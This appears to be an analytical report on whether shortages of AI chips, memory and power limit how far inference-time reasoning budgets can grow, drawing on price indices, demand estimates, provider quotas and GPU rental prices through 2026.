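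The company says demand for HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), which cites Reuters. SK hynix (2026) predicts in its results release that demand for memory will exceed supply through 2030, because the newest processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. It will run one new plant, M15X, at full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4, the latest generation. Another, at Yongin, will be fully operational in 2027. Matsuoka likewise expects meaningful new capacity only in 2027 and 2028.

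The company benefits if customers expect a long shortage, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. It says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that claim includes volumes still under discussion. Signed agreements with 14 customers cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Even so, customers have backed the same forecast with financial commitments of up to five years, and an operating margin of 80% is hard to explain without a severe shortage.

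Even if the shortage lasts until 2030, supply can grow quickly every year and stay below demand. Meanwhile, buyers get less for each dollar. Macquarie, an investment bank, expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027. If they exactly doubled and no other component changed in price, a chip's components would cost 63% more than at the end of 2025. The effect on a whole data center would be smaller. Macquarie estimates that memory makes up about a third of AI data-center spending, so if all memory doubled in price, a fixed budget would still buy about three quarters as much.

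Matsuoka considers two scenarios. In the first, memory prices return to normal from 2028 and the computing power that a dollar buys grows by 25% a year. In the second, the shortage lasts until 2030 and computing power per dollar grows by only 10% a year. If the largest cloud companies kept raising their investment by 70% a year, their purchases of computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year in the first scenario and 1.9-fold in the second. The shortage would be costly but far from enough to stop growth. Matsuoka also treats a peak in demand for memory bandwidth around 2028 as a serious possibility, and manufacturers who remember earlier gluts have reason to expand carefully.

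Memory also limits how fast a finished chip can generate tokens, through its speed as well as its size. In the earlier example of million-token chains, the caches for about 200 users filled only about 3.6 TB of a GB200 rack's 13.4 TB of memory, so the rack reached its bandwidth limit long before it ran out of space.

This makes HBM4 more valuable for long thinking than its volume suggests. Rubin, which uses HBM4, has 16 TB per second of bandwidth, twice as much as a GB300, according to Matsuoka. If the example rack had twice its bandwidth and the same efficiency and delays, it could serve about 440 such users without more memory per user. SK hynix expects to ship more HBM4 than previous-generation memory in the fourth quarter of 2026. Inference capacity for models with long chains of thought can therefore grow faster than the supply of memory in gigabytes, at least while the industry is moving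 to HBM4.

### Electricity

Finished packages still need testing, and Wei said in July that testing machines were scarce because some new products take longer to test. Simple power-management chips were also scarce, although manufacturers make them with decades-old processes. Either shortage can delay a rack, but both should be cheaper to fix than a lack of fabs.

Electricity is a more plausible alternative to chips as the main limit. The stock of chips grew by about 19 million H100e in the year to June 2026. At the earlier figure of about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, the new chips needed around 16 GW. If the stock grew 2.6-fold again, the next year's chips would need about 40 GW at the same efficiency. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but together they would still need a very large amount.

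Matsuoka thinks power limits nearly all data-center sites. In a full building, an owner can install new chips only by removing old ones. Rubin delivers about 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth per watt as the H100, so replacing H100s with Rubin chips raises token output without a larger power connection. But because the old chips are removed, total capacity grows by less than the capacity of the new chips sold.

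Prices are better evidence of which limit is tighter across the industry. If companies couldn't power the chips they already had, unused chips would accumulate, and buyers would have little reason to pay twice as much for memory or sign contracts for 2029. Some buyers might still stockpile chips for unfinished buildings. TSMC worries about this because customers with large stockpiles would later cut their orders.

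In January 2026, TSMC said that the major cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that its own wafers were the main bottleneck, according to Statement Dog's summary. In July, Wei said TSMC was checking the progress of its customers' buildings and racks to make sure that chips would not go into storage. By October, TSMC had sent teams to the United States to inspect construction and power supply, and Wei reported that the cloud companies were ready, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

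TSMC wants investors to believe that demand for its chips is sound, but it would lose money if it built fabs for customers who couldn't use the output, so its inspections are useful evidence. They are also consistent with what happened to memory prices. During 2026, chips, and above all memory, became an even tighter limit worldwide relative to power, though individual sites can still be short of power. If memory makers expanded much faster than they now plan, electricity could become a worldwide limit too.

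### Lead times and skilled labor

Building takes longer at larger scales. Epoch AI identified which project would delay an AI laboratory's investment in computing, depending on the size of the investment.

| Investment by one laboratory | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
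| $10–30 billion | Very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major fab upgrade | 2 years |
| $300 billion | New leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times on average. Epoch AI argues that investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase all at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They will invest in stages, waiting for the results of each stage before paying for the next. Longer lead times delay those results, and so delay each later investment decision.

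OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing when Epoch AI made its forecast, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expects the delays to push this back to around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI gives several ways this could be wrong. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. Better measurements of what AI can do might also let investors judge a project before it is complete. Epoch AI thinks each tenfold increase could plausibly add as little as four months.

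Events in 2026 count against one part of the argument, that companies will wait to see what the last stage has earned before paying for the next. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on computing as in 2025. Memory customers signed contracts for years ahead, and some reportedly offered to finance SK hynix's new production lines.

Chipmakers still face physical delays and the risk that demand will fall. SK hynix's finance chief said in October that large companies were looking more closely at the returns and timing of their projects. A market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) warned that any decision by AI laboratories to slow down would quickly affect chipmakers. A manufacturer that fears such a slowdown will build less than its customers request. If demand holds, those customers can't quickly make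 up the difference.

Chip factories also need experienced workers. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that shortages of skilled labor make a cumulative computing capacity above 10³⁶ operations unlikely by 2034. They say this lowers the chance of some near-term scenarios for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

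That ceiling is very high. The 31 million H100e of mid-2026, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, could perform about 10³⁰ operations in a year of running nonstop. Even if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year until the end of 2034, the cumulative total would be around 3.5 × 10³³, nearly 300 times below the ceiling of 10³⁶. (Counting faster 8-bit operations would double the total.) To reach the ceiling, the stock would have to grow about fivefold every year. A shortage of skilled labor may well delay particular fabs, but this estimate rules out only an explosive expansion. Negele and his coauthors consider a significant increase in manufacturing plausible.

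### Why forecasts for training don't settle the matter

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more optimistic, and expects there to be enough chips for training compute to keep growing until 2030. Chip supply could still tightly limit thinking budgets, because a training run uses only part of the world's chips.

If the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips, its developer could make the next run ten times as large by using 10%, even if the world's stock didn't grow. Epoch AI expects laboratories to expand training in a similar way. In its lead-time argument, it says they might keep increasing training computing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if their total investment slows. The average thinking budget has much less room to grow this way because it already depends on all the chips that serve users.

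The memory shortage also limits long chains of thought more than most training, because long chains of thought depend more on memory bandwidth and most training depends more on arithmetic speed. A forecast based on arithmetic speed alone can therefore be right about training but too optimistic about thinking.

Growth in training can come at the expense of users. If a laboratory has 2.5 times as many chips next year and raises the share for research and training from half to three quarters, the computing power for that work grows 3.75-fold, while the computing power for users grows by only 25%.

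## How far can cheaper tokens make up for scarce chips?

When the supply of chips that serve users grows by only 25% in a year, longer thinking has to come mainly from using each chip better. Developers can improve models and software within months, without waiting for a new factory to be built. Long thinking strains memory bandwidth the most, so improvements that reduce that strain should help most.

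### More thinking from the same chip

The most thorough method is to replace a large model with a small one that does as well, which saves memory, bandwidth and arithmetic together. Developers can do this through distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a large model's written reasoning on many problems. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag the best models by a year or less. A top consumer card has 32 GB of memory, about a sixteenth of what Kimi K2.6's weights need. But Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size probably also can't be good general agents.

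A sparse model saves arithmetic by dividing most of its weights into groups called experts and sending each token through only a few of them. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from 2025, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. This takes about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all the weights would. It saves no memory, because the next token may go to any of the experts.

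Sparse models also run inefficiently unless thousands of people use them at once, because each expert otherwise gets too few tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy. Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1 costs $21 per million tokens on a server with eight H100s and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 chips. They are promoting a rival chip for small customers, and the server's cost falls to $9.41 if each user accepts 6 tokens per second instead of 17. The largest AI companies have enough users to get most of the benefit of scale.

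Lower precision saves memory and bandwidth because the chips hold and read fewer bits for each weight. DeepSeek-R1's weights would take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. At 4 bits, Yuan and Long put the total at about 400 GB, a saving of 40%. Blackwell chips also do 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 has no 4-bit mode, so it saves only memory and bandwidth. From 4 bits, developers can halve the precision only twice more before reaching a single bit per weight, and each halving makes the weights less exact.

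For long chains of thought, compressing the KV cache matters more. Kimi's published design stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, while ordinary attention with the same 64 heads would store about 20,000, or 36 times as many. Without the compression, the rack in the earlier example of million-token chains could serve about six users at a time instead of 200. With sparse attention, which Epoch AI also lists among recent improvements, the model reads only part of the cache for each new token.

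Finally, a model can reach its answer in fewer tokens, which saves every resource and the user's time. The clearest measured case is the roughly ninefold drop in tokens on FrontierMath during 2025. Halving a very long chain cuts cache reading to about a quarter, so the saving in bandwidth is larger than the saving in tokens. Epoch AI notes that models are also getting better at reasoning within a single pass, without writing the steps down. If that takes larger models, they will use up some of the saving.

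The estimate of 20 billion tokens per second for all Blackwell racks already assumes a sparse model with 4-bit weights, a compressed cache and speculative decoding, so multiplying the earlier token totals by all these gains would count some of them twice. Further gains have to come from smaller models, shorter reasoning, or better versions of the same techniques.

### Three ways to measure the price

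Outsiders can rarely measure how much chip time an answer takes, so they study prices. They can easily confuse the price of a token, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, and the cost of completing a task with the best model available, which can move in opposite directions. In an example from *The Price of Progress*, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a small gain in performance takes 100 times as much inference, so the best answer costs ten times as much as before.

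Providers publish their prices per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the median, which fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But a median also falls when providers add many small models to their lists, even if nobody cuts a price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, therefore built one index that follows the same models from month to month and another that adjusts for quality. The second estimates each model's capability from thousands of benchmark scores and fits the equation

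$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here *p* is the list price of model *e* in month *t*, *θ* is the model's capability, and *β* is how much the price rises with capability. *α* is a constant, and *ε* is an error term. The month effects *δ* measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changed.

Researchers measure the cost of fixed performance by finding the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. Epoch AI's first estimate, from 2025, compared prices per token without accounting for how many tokens each model needed. *The Price of Progress* multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its main result covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative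 technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's newest estimate, which compares the cheapest combinations of model and reasoning setting on five benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models | List price per token | January 2025–July 2026 | 7% cheaper |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | List price per token at equal capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper |
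| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Median list price per token | 2023–2026 | about 4 times cheaper |
| Epoch AI, first estimate | Price per token at equal score | April 2023–March 2025 | 50 times cheaper (median) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a benchmark run at equal score | April 2024–November 2025 | 5–10 times cheaper |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach an equal score | since 2023 | 13 times cheaper |
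| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a benchmark run with the best model | April 2024–November 2025 | 3–18 times more expensive |

The 50-fold figure is the median of results that ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* attributes its lower figure to counting tokens, studying a later period and including almost ten times as many models per test. Epoch AI has since said its older figure isn't ideal evidence, because it doesn't account for reasoning models and is unusually vulnerable to models having seen the test questions in training.

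The cost of achieving a given level of performance falls fastest soon after models first reach it. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In their most striking case, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* likewise finds a 31-fold annual fall for its highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A study with more newly reached scores in its sample will therefore report a faster decline.

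Zhu's rate is slower partly because the index averages all models on sale instead of following the best-value model. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, so the broader sample can't explain the whole gap. The rest could come from models needing fewer tokens per answer, from the different periods, or from the choice of tests. Quality-adjusted prices also stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026, though the data are too noisy to rule out a modest decline.

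The price of a completed task is harder to establish. Zhu reported a result in August 2026 but withdrew it in November. The estimates range from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120%, depending on the method and the months covered, and none can be distinguished from no change. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's data on the cheapest ways to reach each score, so it can neither confirm nor refute the 13-fold decline.

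*The Price of Progress* finds that costs have clearly risen for the best models. On GPQA Diamond, performance at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as performance overall, so roughly half of the progress came with higher spending. Spending mattered much less on the other two tests. The 3- to 18-fold rise in costs is based on only a handful of record-setting models per test, but it is in line with the growth in thinking budgets since o1.

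### From prices to chips

A lower price saves chips only if it reflects less work. *The Price of Progress* separates the causes by comparing all models with open ones. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. If closed models get cheaper faster, the difference probably comes from shrinking margins. Dividing the fall in open-model prices by the improvement in computing power per dollar, about 1.43-fold a year, leaves the part due to better models and software:

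$$\text{GPQA Diamond: } 5.3 \approx 3.2 \times 1.43 \times 1.15$$

$$\text{AIME: } 11.7 \approx 3.3 \times 1.43 \times 2.5$$

The factors on the right are better models and software, cheaper hardware, and lower margins. Costs fell more than twice as fast on AIME as on GPQA Diamond, but nearly all of the difference came from margins.

The first factor is the one to use for thinking budgets, because the growth in chip supply already includes better hardware, and adding it as an efficiency gain would count it twice. That leaves a roughly threefold yearly reduction in the chip time needed for a given result. The 90% intervals run from about 1.4- to 8-fold, and the estimate covers only the open models that offered the best value. Across all open models, the same method shows no clear gain on GPQA Diamond.

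Recent price cuts also don't necessarily mean that tokens take less chip time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Semafor's *AI price war begins* puts the price per token of Anthropic's Fable at roughly 50 times that of DeepSeek's V4, but Fable probably doesn't need 50 times as much chip time. If half of OpenAI's price is profit, as Epoch AI guessed, the company could halve its price without saving any chip time.

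New capabilities may carry an especially large premium. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge more for a level of performance that nobody else offers, which would explain why prices fall fastest at first. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* concludes that production costs needn't be falling at the same rate as prices. During a chip shortage, providers can also keep prices steady while their costs fall, so the flat prices that Zhu found in early 2026 don't necessarily mean that technical progress had stopped.

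### Does the cost of thinking go away?

Ord argues that inference changes the economics of AI because its cost recurs. Unlike the cost of a training run, it grows with the number of users, with how much each of them uses the model, and with every month of use. If a user will pay *w* for an answer and each token costs the provider *c*, the longest thinking budget that doesn't lose money is

$$T_{\max} = \frac{w}{c}$$

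To make the thinking budget 100 times as long, the provider needs users who will pay 100 times as much per query, or tokens that cost a hundredth as much. Ord guesses that users won't pay proportionally more for longer thinking. If he is right, budgets can grow tenfold only after better algorithms and cheaper chips have cut the cost of a token to a tenth. He expects most users to reach this limit soon and specialists somewhat later.

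Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden is real but temporary. In its example, an AI can at first perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also pointed out that Ord's analysis of agent costs included only models that were the best available when they came out. That analysis can't show how cheaply a later model does the same work. Epoch AI acknowledged that the decline in costs might slow, for instance if small models reach a limit on what they can learn.

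For a task that stays the same, Epoch AI has the better argument. Even if the chip time needed falls only threefold a year, a job that takes an hour today would take less than seven minutes in two years. Ord is right about users who keep moving to harder tasks and newer models, as the rising cost of frontier benchmark runs suggests. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale also rose, by about 7% a year. Someone who bought an average new model in July 2026 got a better model than in January 2025 but slightly fewer tokens per dollar, so the same money didn't buy a longer chain of thought.

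Ord's argument is weakest on willingness to pay. If more thinking lets a model finish a day's work instead of a minute's, the answer is worth far more to the user. When Redwood Research capped AI spending at a fraction of human pay, models succeeded less often on longer tasks, but when they did succeed, they were more likely to stay within the cap. Cost relative to human labor therefore didn't stop them from doing longer work.

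However, users can't quickly get more chips made by paying more. If everyone offers ten times as much for longer answers, providers can take some chips from research or outbid other companies for them, but after that the price rises. Ord's condition therefore holds for the average thinking budget even if he is wrong about what people will pay. With the same chips and number of queries, making the average budget ten times longer requires each token to use a tenth as much chip time. Epoch AI's reply is still relevant, because a better model may give many users the result they want without thinking ten times as long.

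### More use instead of longer thinking

Even a real saving in chip time may not go into longer thinking. In the 19th century, more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it in total, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney argue in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) that inference may follow the same pattern, because people find more demanding uses for more capable models.

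The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose the chip time and the price of a token both fall by a factor *g*, and the number of tokens that people want rises by *g* to the power *e*. The total demand for chip time then changes by a factor of

$$g^{\,e-1}$$

If tokens become ten times cheaper and *e* is 0.5, people use about three times as many tokens and two thirds of the chip time is free. If *e* is 1, no chip time is left over. If *e* is 1.3, people want 20 times as many tokens, which would take twice as many chips.

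Recent spending suggests that demand responds strongly to price. The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reports that token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while total spending roughly doubled in the latest year. When spending rises as prices fall, use must be growing faster than prices are falling. This doesn't prove that *e* is above 1, because better models and new products would have raised demand even at constant prices. But the same article quotes an investor, Louis Navellier, on reports that users are holding back because of cost, and those users would presumably want more tokens if the price fell.

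Some of the savings from cheaper tokens go into more thinking. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of writing to the cache by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1. The new model still cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, about 18% more than Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers were more expensive. The savings also have to cover users' additional queries.

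If better models and software cut the chip time per token to a third and the number of queries doubles, the average token budget per query can grow by only 50% on the same chips. If queries triple, the budget can't grow at all, and if they increase tenfold, it has to shrink by 70%.

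## Is demand already outrunning supply?

In a May 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that people and companies wanted between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second at current prices, and that this demand was growing roughly tenfold a year. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year. But nobody counts the world's tokens, so the demand figures come from a company announcement, an outside estimate and the habits of some unusually heavy users.

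### Where the estimates come from

Google announced that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products. That very likely includes both input and output tokens. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, Google's models generate about 130 million tokens per second.

The technology newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* (DeLong, 2026) reports the newsletter's estimate that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. If both figures cover the same quarter, customers paid an average of 75 cents per million tokens. Most of the traffic must therefore have been cheap, such as input text, requests to small models and use of free services.

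Epoch AI also worked upwards from software engineers, who use AI more intensively than anyone else. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. With 25 input tokens for each output token, most of them at the lower price for cached text, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which at the same ratio is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, so Epoch AI assumed about 14 million daily users:

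$$\frac{14.1\text{ million} \times 1\text{ million tokens}}{86{,}400\text{ seconds}} \approx 160\text{ million tokens per second}$$

$$\frac{14.1\text{ million} \times 25\text{ million tokens}}{86{,}400\text{ seconds}} \approx 4.1\text{ billion tokens per second}$$

The top of this range is a poor measure of current demand because it assumes that developers everywhere reach one rich company's spending limit. If 14 million people spent $300 every weekday, they would pay about $1.1 trillion a year, nine times the annual rate implied by Exponential View's $30 billion a quarter. The bottom of the range is more plausible, but it still assumes that developers everywhere use as many tokens as the average Meta employee.

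Based on Epoch AI's supply estimates, the world's Blackwell racks could meet the highest demand estimate if each request had 25,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million output tokens per second, enough for the lowest estimate but not the highest. Exponential View's total of 5 billion tokens per second probably includes input. The same racks could read and write 65 to 180 billion tokens per second, so that total is only 3% to 8% of their capacity.

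The supply estimate assumes that every Blackwell rack serves one mid-sized model around the clock. Many real chips do research or other work, and the best models may need more chip time per token, so the estimate doesn't imply that more than 90% of the chips were idle. The levels of supply and demand are too uncertain to show a shortage or rule one out, so Epoch AI's argument depends on growth rates.

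### Is use really growing tenfold?

If supply starts at *S* and grows by a factor *w* each year, while demand starts at a lower level *D* and grows by a faster factor *g*, demand catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln(g/w)}\ \text{years}$$

If demand starts at a quarter of supply and grows tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold, demand catches up in about 15 months. If demand grows 4.7-fold a year, catching up takes more than four years, and if it grows threefold, it never catches up.

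Google's own announcements, which Matsuoka collected, show how much the growth rate depends on the dates.

| Month | Google's tokens per month | Growth since the previous row, per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 49-fold |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 11-fold |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 4.7-fold |

Epoch AI's tenfold rate fits the middle of 2025, but growth was slower in the months just before its study. Other counts also grew more slowly. Matsuoka puts growth at four- to sixfold a year for OpenRouter and about 2.9-fold for Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reports that developers' use of OpenAI's models grew faster, from 6 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March, or at least sixfold a year. Exponential View's total,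 the source of Epoch AI's figure for all providers, did grow about tenfold.

Epoch AI concedes that these are imperfect proxies. It doesn't know which models produced the tokens, and if users move from large models to small ones, the count can rise steeply without requiring more chips. The totals mix input with output, and contexts have been getting longer. GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 at launch, so some of the growth is a response to cheaper tokens. Better models also make new uses possible, and better software lets smaller models do work that used to need larger ones.

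A more basic problem is that these counts include only tokens that chips processed, so they miss demand from requests that providers turned away. Use can't exceed what the chips can process. If it grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4-fold, smaller models, better software or previously idle chips must have made up the difference.

### What people use when someone else pays

Use inside OpenAI gives some idea of how much AI people would use if cost hardly limited them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents worked about 25 hours for every eight hours that people in the research organization worked.

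The growth was uneven. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's spending, which was near zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It then stayed flat until late July and climbed to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that employees had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the monthly doubling reflects a jump after a better tool arrived, and it may not last.

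OpenAI's researchers are not typical users. They can try models before release, much of their work is writing code and running experiments, and their employer provides the chips. Even within OpenAI, their use grew faster than other teams'. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, is an extreme case: he ran about 100 coding agents at once on his own project. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* (2026), he used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, and OpenAI covered the cost. About 22,000 people using tokens at his rate would process as many as Exponential View counted for the whole world. Few people would pay $1.3 million a month for this, but demand could grow a great deal if the price fell far enough.

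### Quotas, outages and cancelled products

A shortage should be visible even without counting tokens. The clearest sign came in late March 2026, when some of Claude's heaviest users ran through their five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, as Scientific American reported. Anthropic had made sessions use up that allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, while leaving weekly limits unchanged. In a notice quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*, Anthropic cited growing demand and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they hadn't hit before. It advised them to move long background jobs to quieter hours.

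Claude also broke down often. It was available to developers 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. That is almost 23 hours of outages, compared with about 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually manage. GitHub introduced new limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, and the coding company Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas. OpenAI decided to close its video generator, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was shelving projects because it didn't have the computing power.

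A shortage of chips probably caused Anthropic's quotas. Quotas alone don't prove a shortage, since a company might also use them to push customers onto more expensive plans, but Anthropic loosened its quotas as soon as it got more chips. When it rented the Colossus 1 data center in May, it doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, and ended the tool's peak-hour reductions. ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* reports that developers on the lowest paid tier could now send Anthropic's Opus models 500,000 input tokens per minute instead of 30,000.

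Disputes over quotas have continued. In November 2026, a US judge let parts of a lawsuit proceed over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Claude Max plans, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). The case is about advertising, though, and offers little evidence of how scarce chips were by then.

### The rent on old chips

More recent evidence comes from the rental market, where prices rose in 2026. A chip should normally rent for less as it ages, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. An H100 cost a little under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 by early August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures published in October by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on prices from Ornn Data. Since January,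 rents had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory. If renters had only wanted processing power, the two chips' rents should have risen by similar amounts. The difference between the increases suggests that renters were short of memory in particular.

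The exact percentages are less reliable. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report that also relies on Ornn's data, gives increases of 54%, 111% and 143% for the same three chips. It adds that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, so the shortage in this market began in the spring. Estimates of the price on a given day also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, almost 30% above what customers paid.

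Rents were still high at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied price at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, with the H100 and H200 also up on the week. Implied prices are not records of deals. Part of the rise may reflect the cost of memory, which makes new chips more expensive and old ones more valuable. That would still be a shortage, but it would have started with supply rather than demand. Many customers won't pay the higher rents until later, because they signed fixed-price contracts when rents were lower.

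### Prices of the best models

As the last section described, the leading laboratories cut or froze their list prices in the summer of 2026, although Epoch AI had predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Heim's explanation in Scientific American is that companies would rather limit everyone's use than raise prices, at least for now.

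Heavy users are paying more in other ways. In April OpenAI began charging companies for its coding agent, Codex, by the token instead of by the message, and GitHub soon made a similar change to Copilot. Under token pricing, someone who runs agents all day pays far more, even if the price per token stays the same. Buyers also pay a large premium for the best models. Matsuoka found that Anthropic received about 42% of spending on OpenRouter in late May with 11% of the tokens, so its customers paid about six times as much per token as other companies' customers.

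### Microsoft's unmet demand

Cloud companies rent computing power to others, so they see unmet demand directly, but they also have an interest in overstating it. MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in April that demand exceeded available capacity, and that the company expected to remain short of capacity throughout 2026. Its cloud business, Azure, had done better than forecast that quarter because new capacity came online early. Like Anthropic's change of limits in May, this suggests that customers were waiting. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's $41B AI spending drives Azure growth and beats expectations* (2026) reports that Hood said in July that efficiency gains turned into revenue within the same quarter. This also suggests a shortage, because a company with idle machines would gain much less revenue from making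 them more efficient.

By October Azure was growing by 48% a year, and *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft expected growth of 49% to 50% in the next quarter. Some of the capacity it had ordered from other companies arrived late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* (2026) notes that a lack of computing power has held the business back for years.

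However, Microsoft's new commercial contracts fell 12% from a year earlier, and its backlog of signed but undelivered contracts stayed at about $677 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). A few very large contracts can greatly change the quarterly total, but if it keeps falling, demand for future capacity may be weakening even while existing machines are fully used.

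### The case that demand is overstated

In a July 2026 preprint, Matsuoka accepts that chips were scarce but doubts that demand is growing as fast as the token counts. Google puts AI summaries in its search results, so those tokens reflect its product strategy rather than what anyone would pay for. OpenRouter's traffic grows when existing customers start sending their requests through it, even though worldwide traffic stays the same. Some Chinese providers sell below cost. Agents use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people do, largely because they keep rereading the same context. Companies also tend to publish their token counts only when the numbers are spectacular.

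After allowing for these objections, Matsuoka estimates that underlying demand is growing two- to threefold a year, not the four- to sevenfold implied by the raw counts. At that rate, supply would catch up. But the estimate is a judgment, and Matsuoka does not calculate it from the objections.

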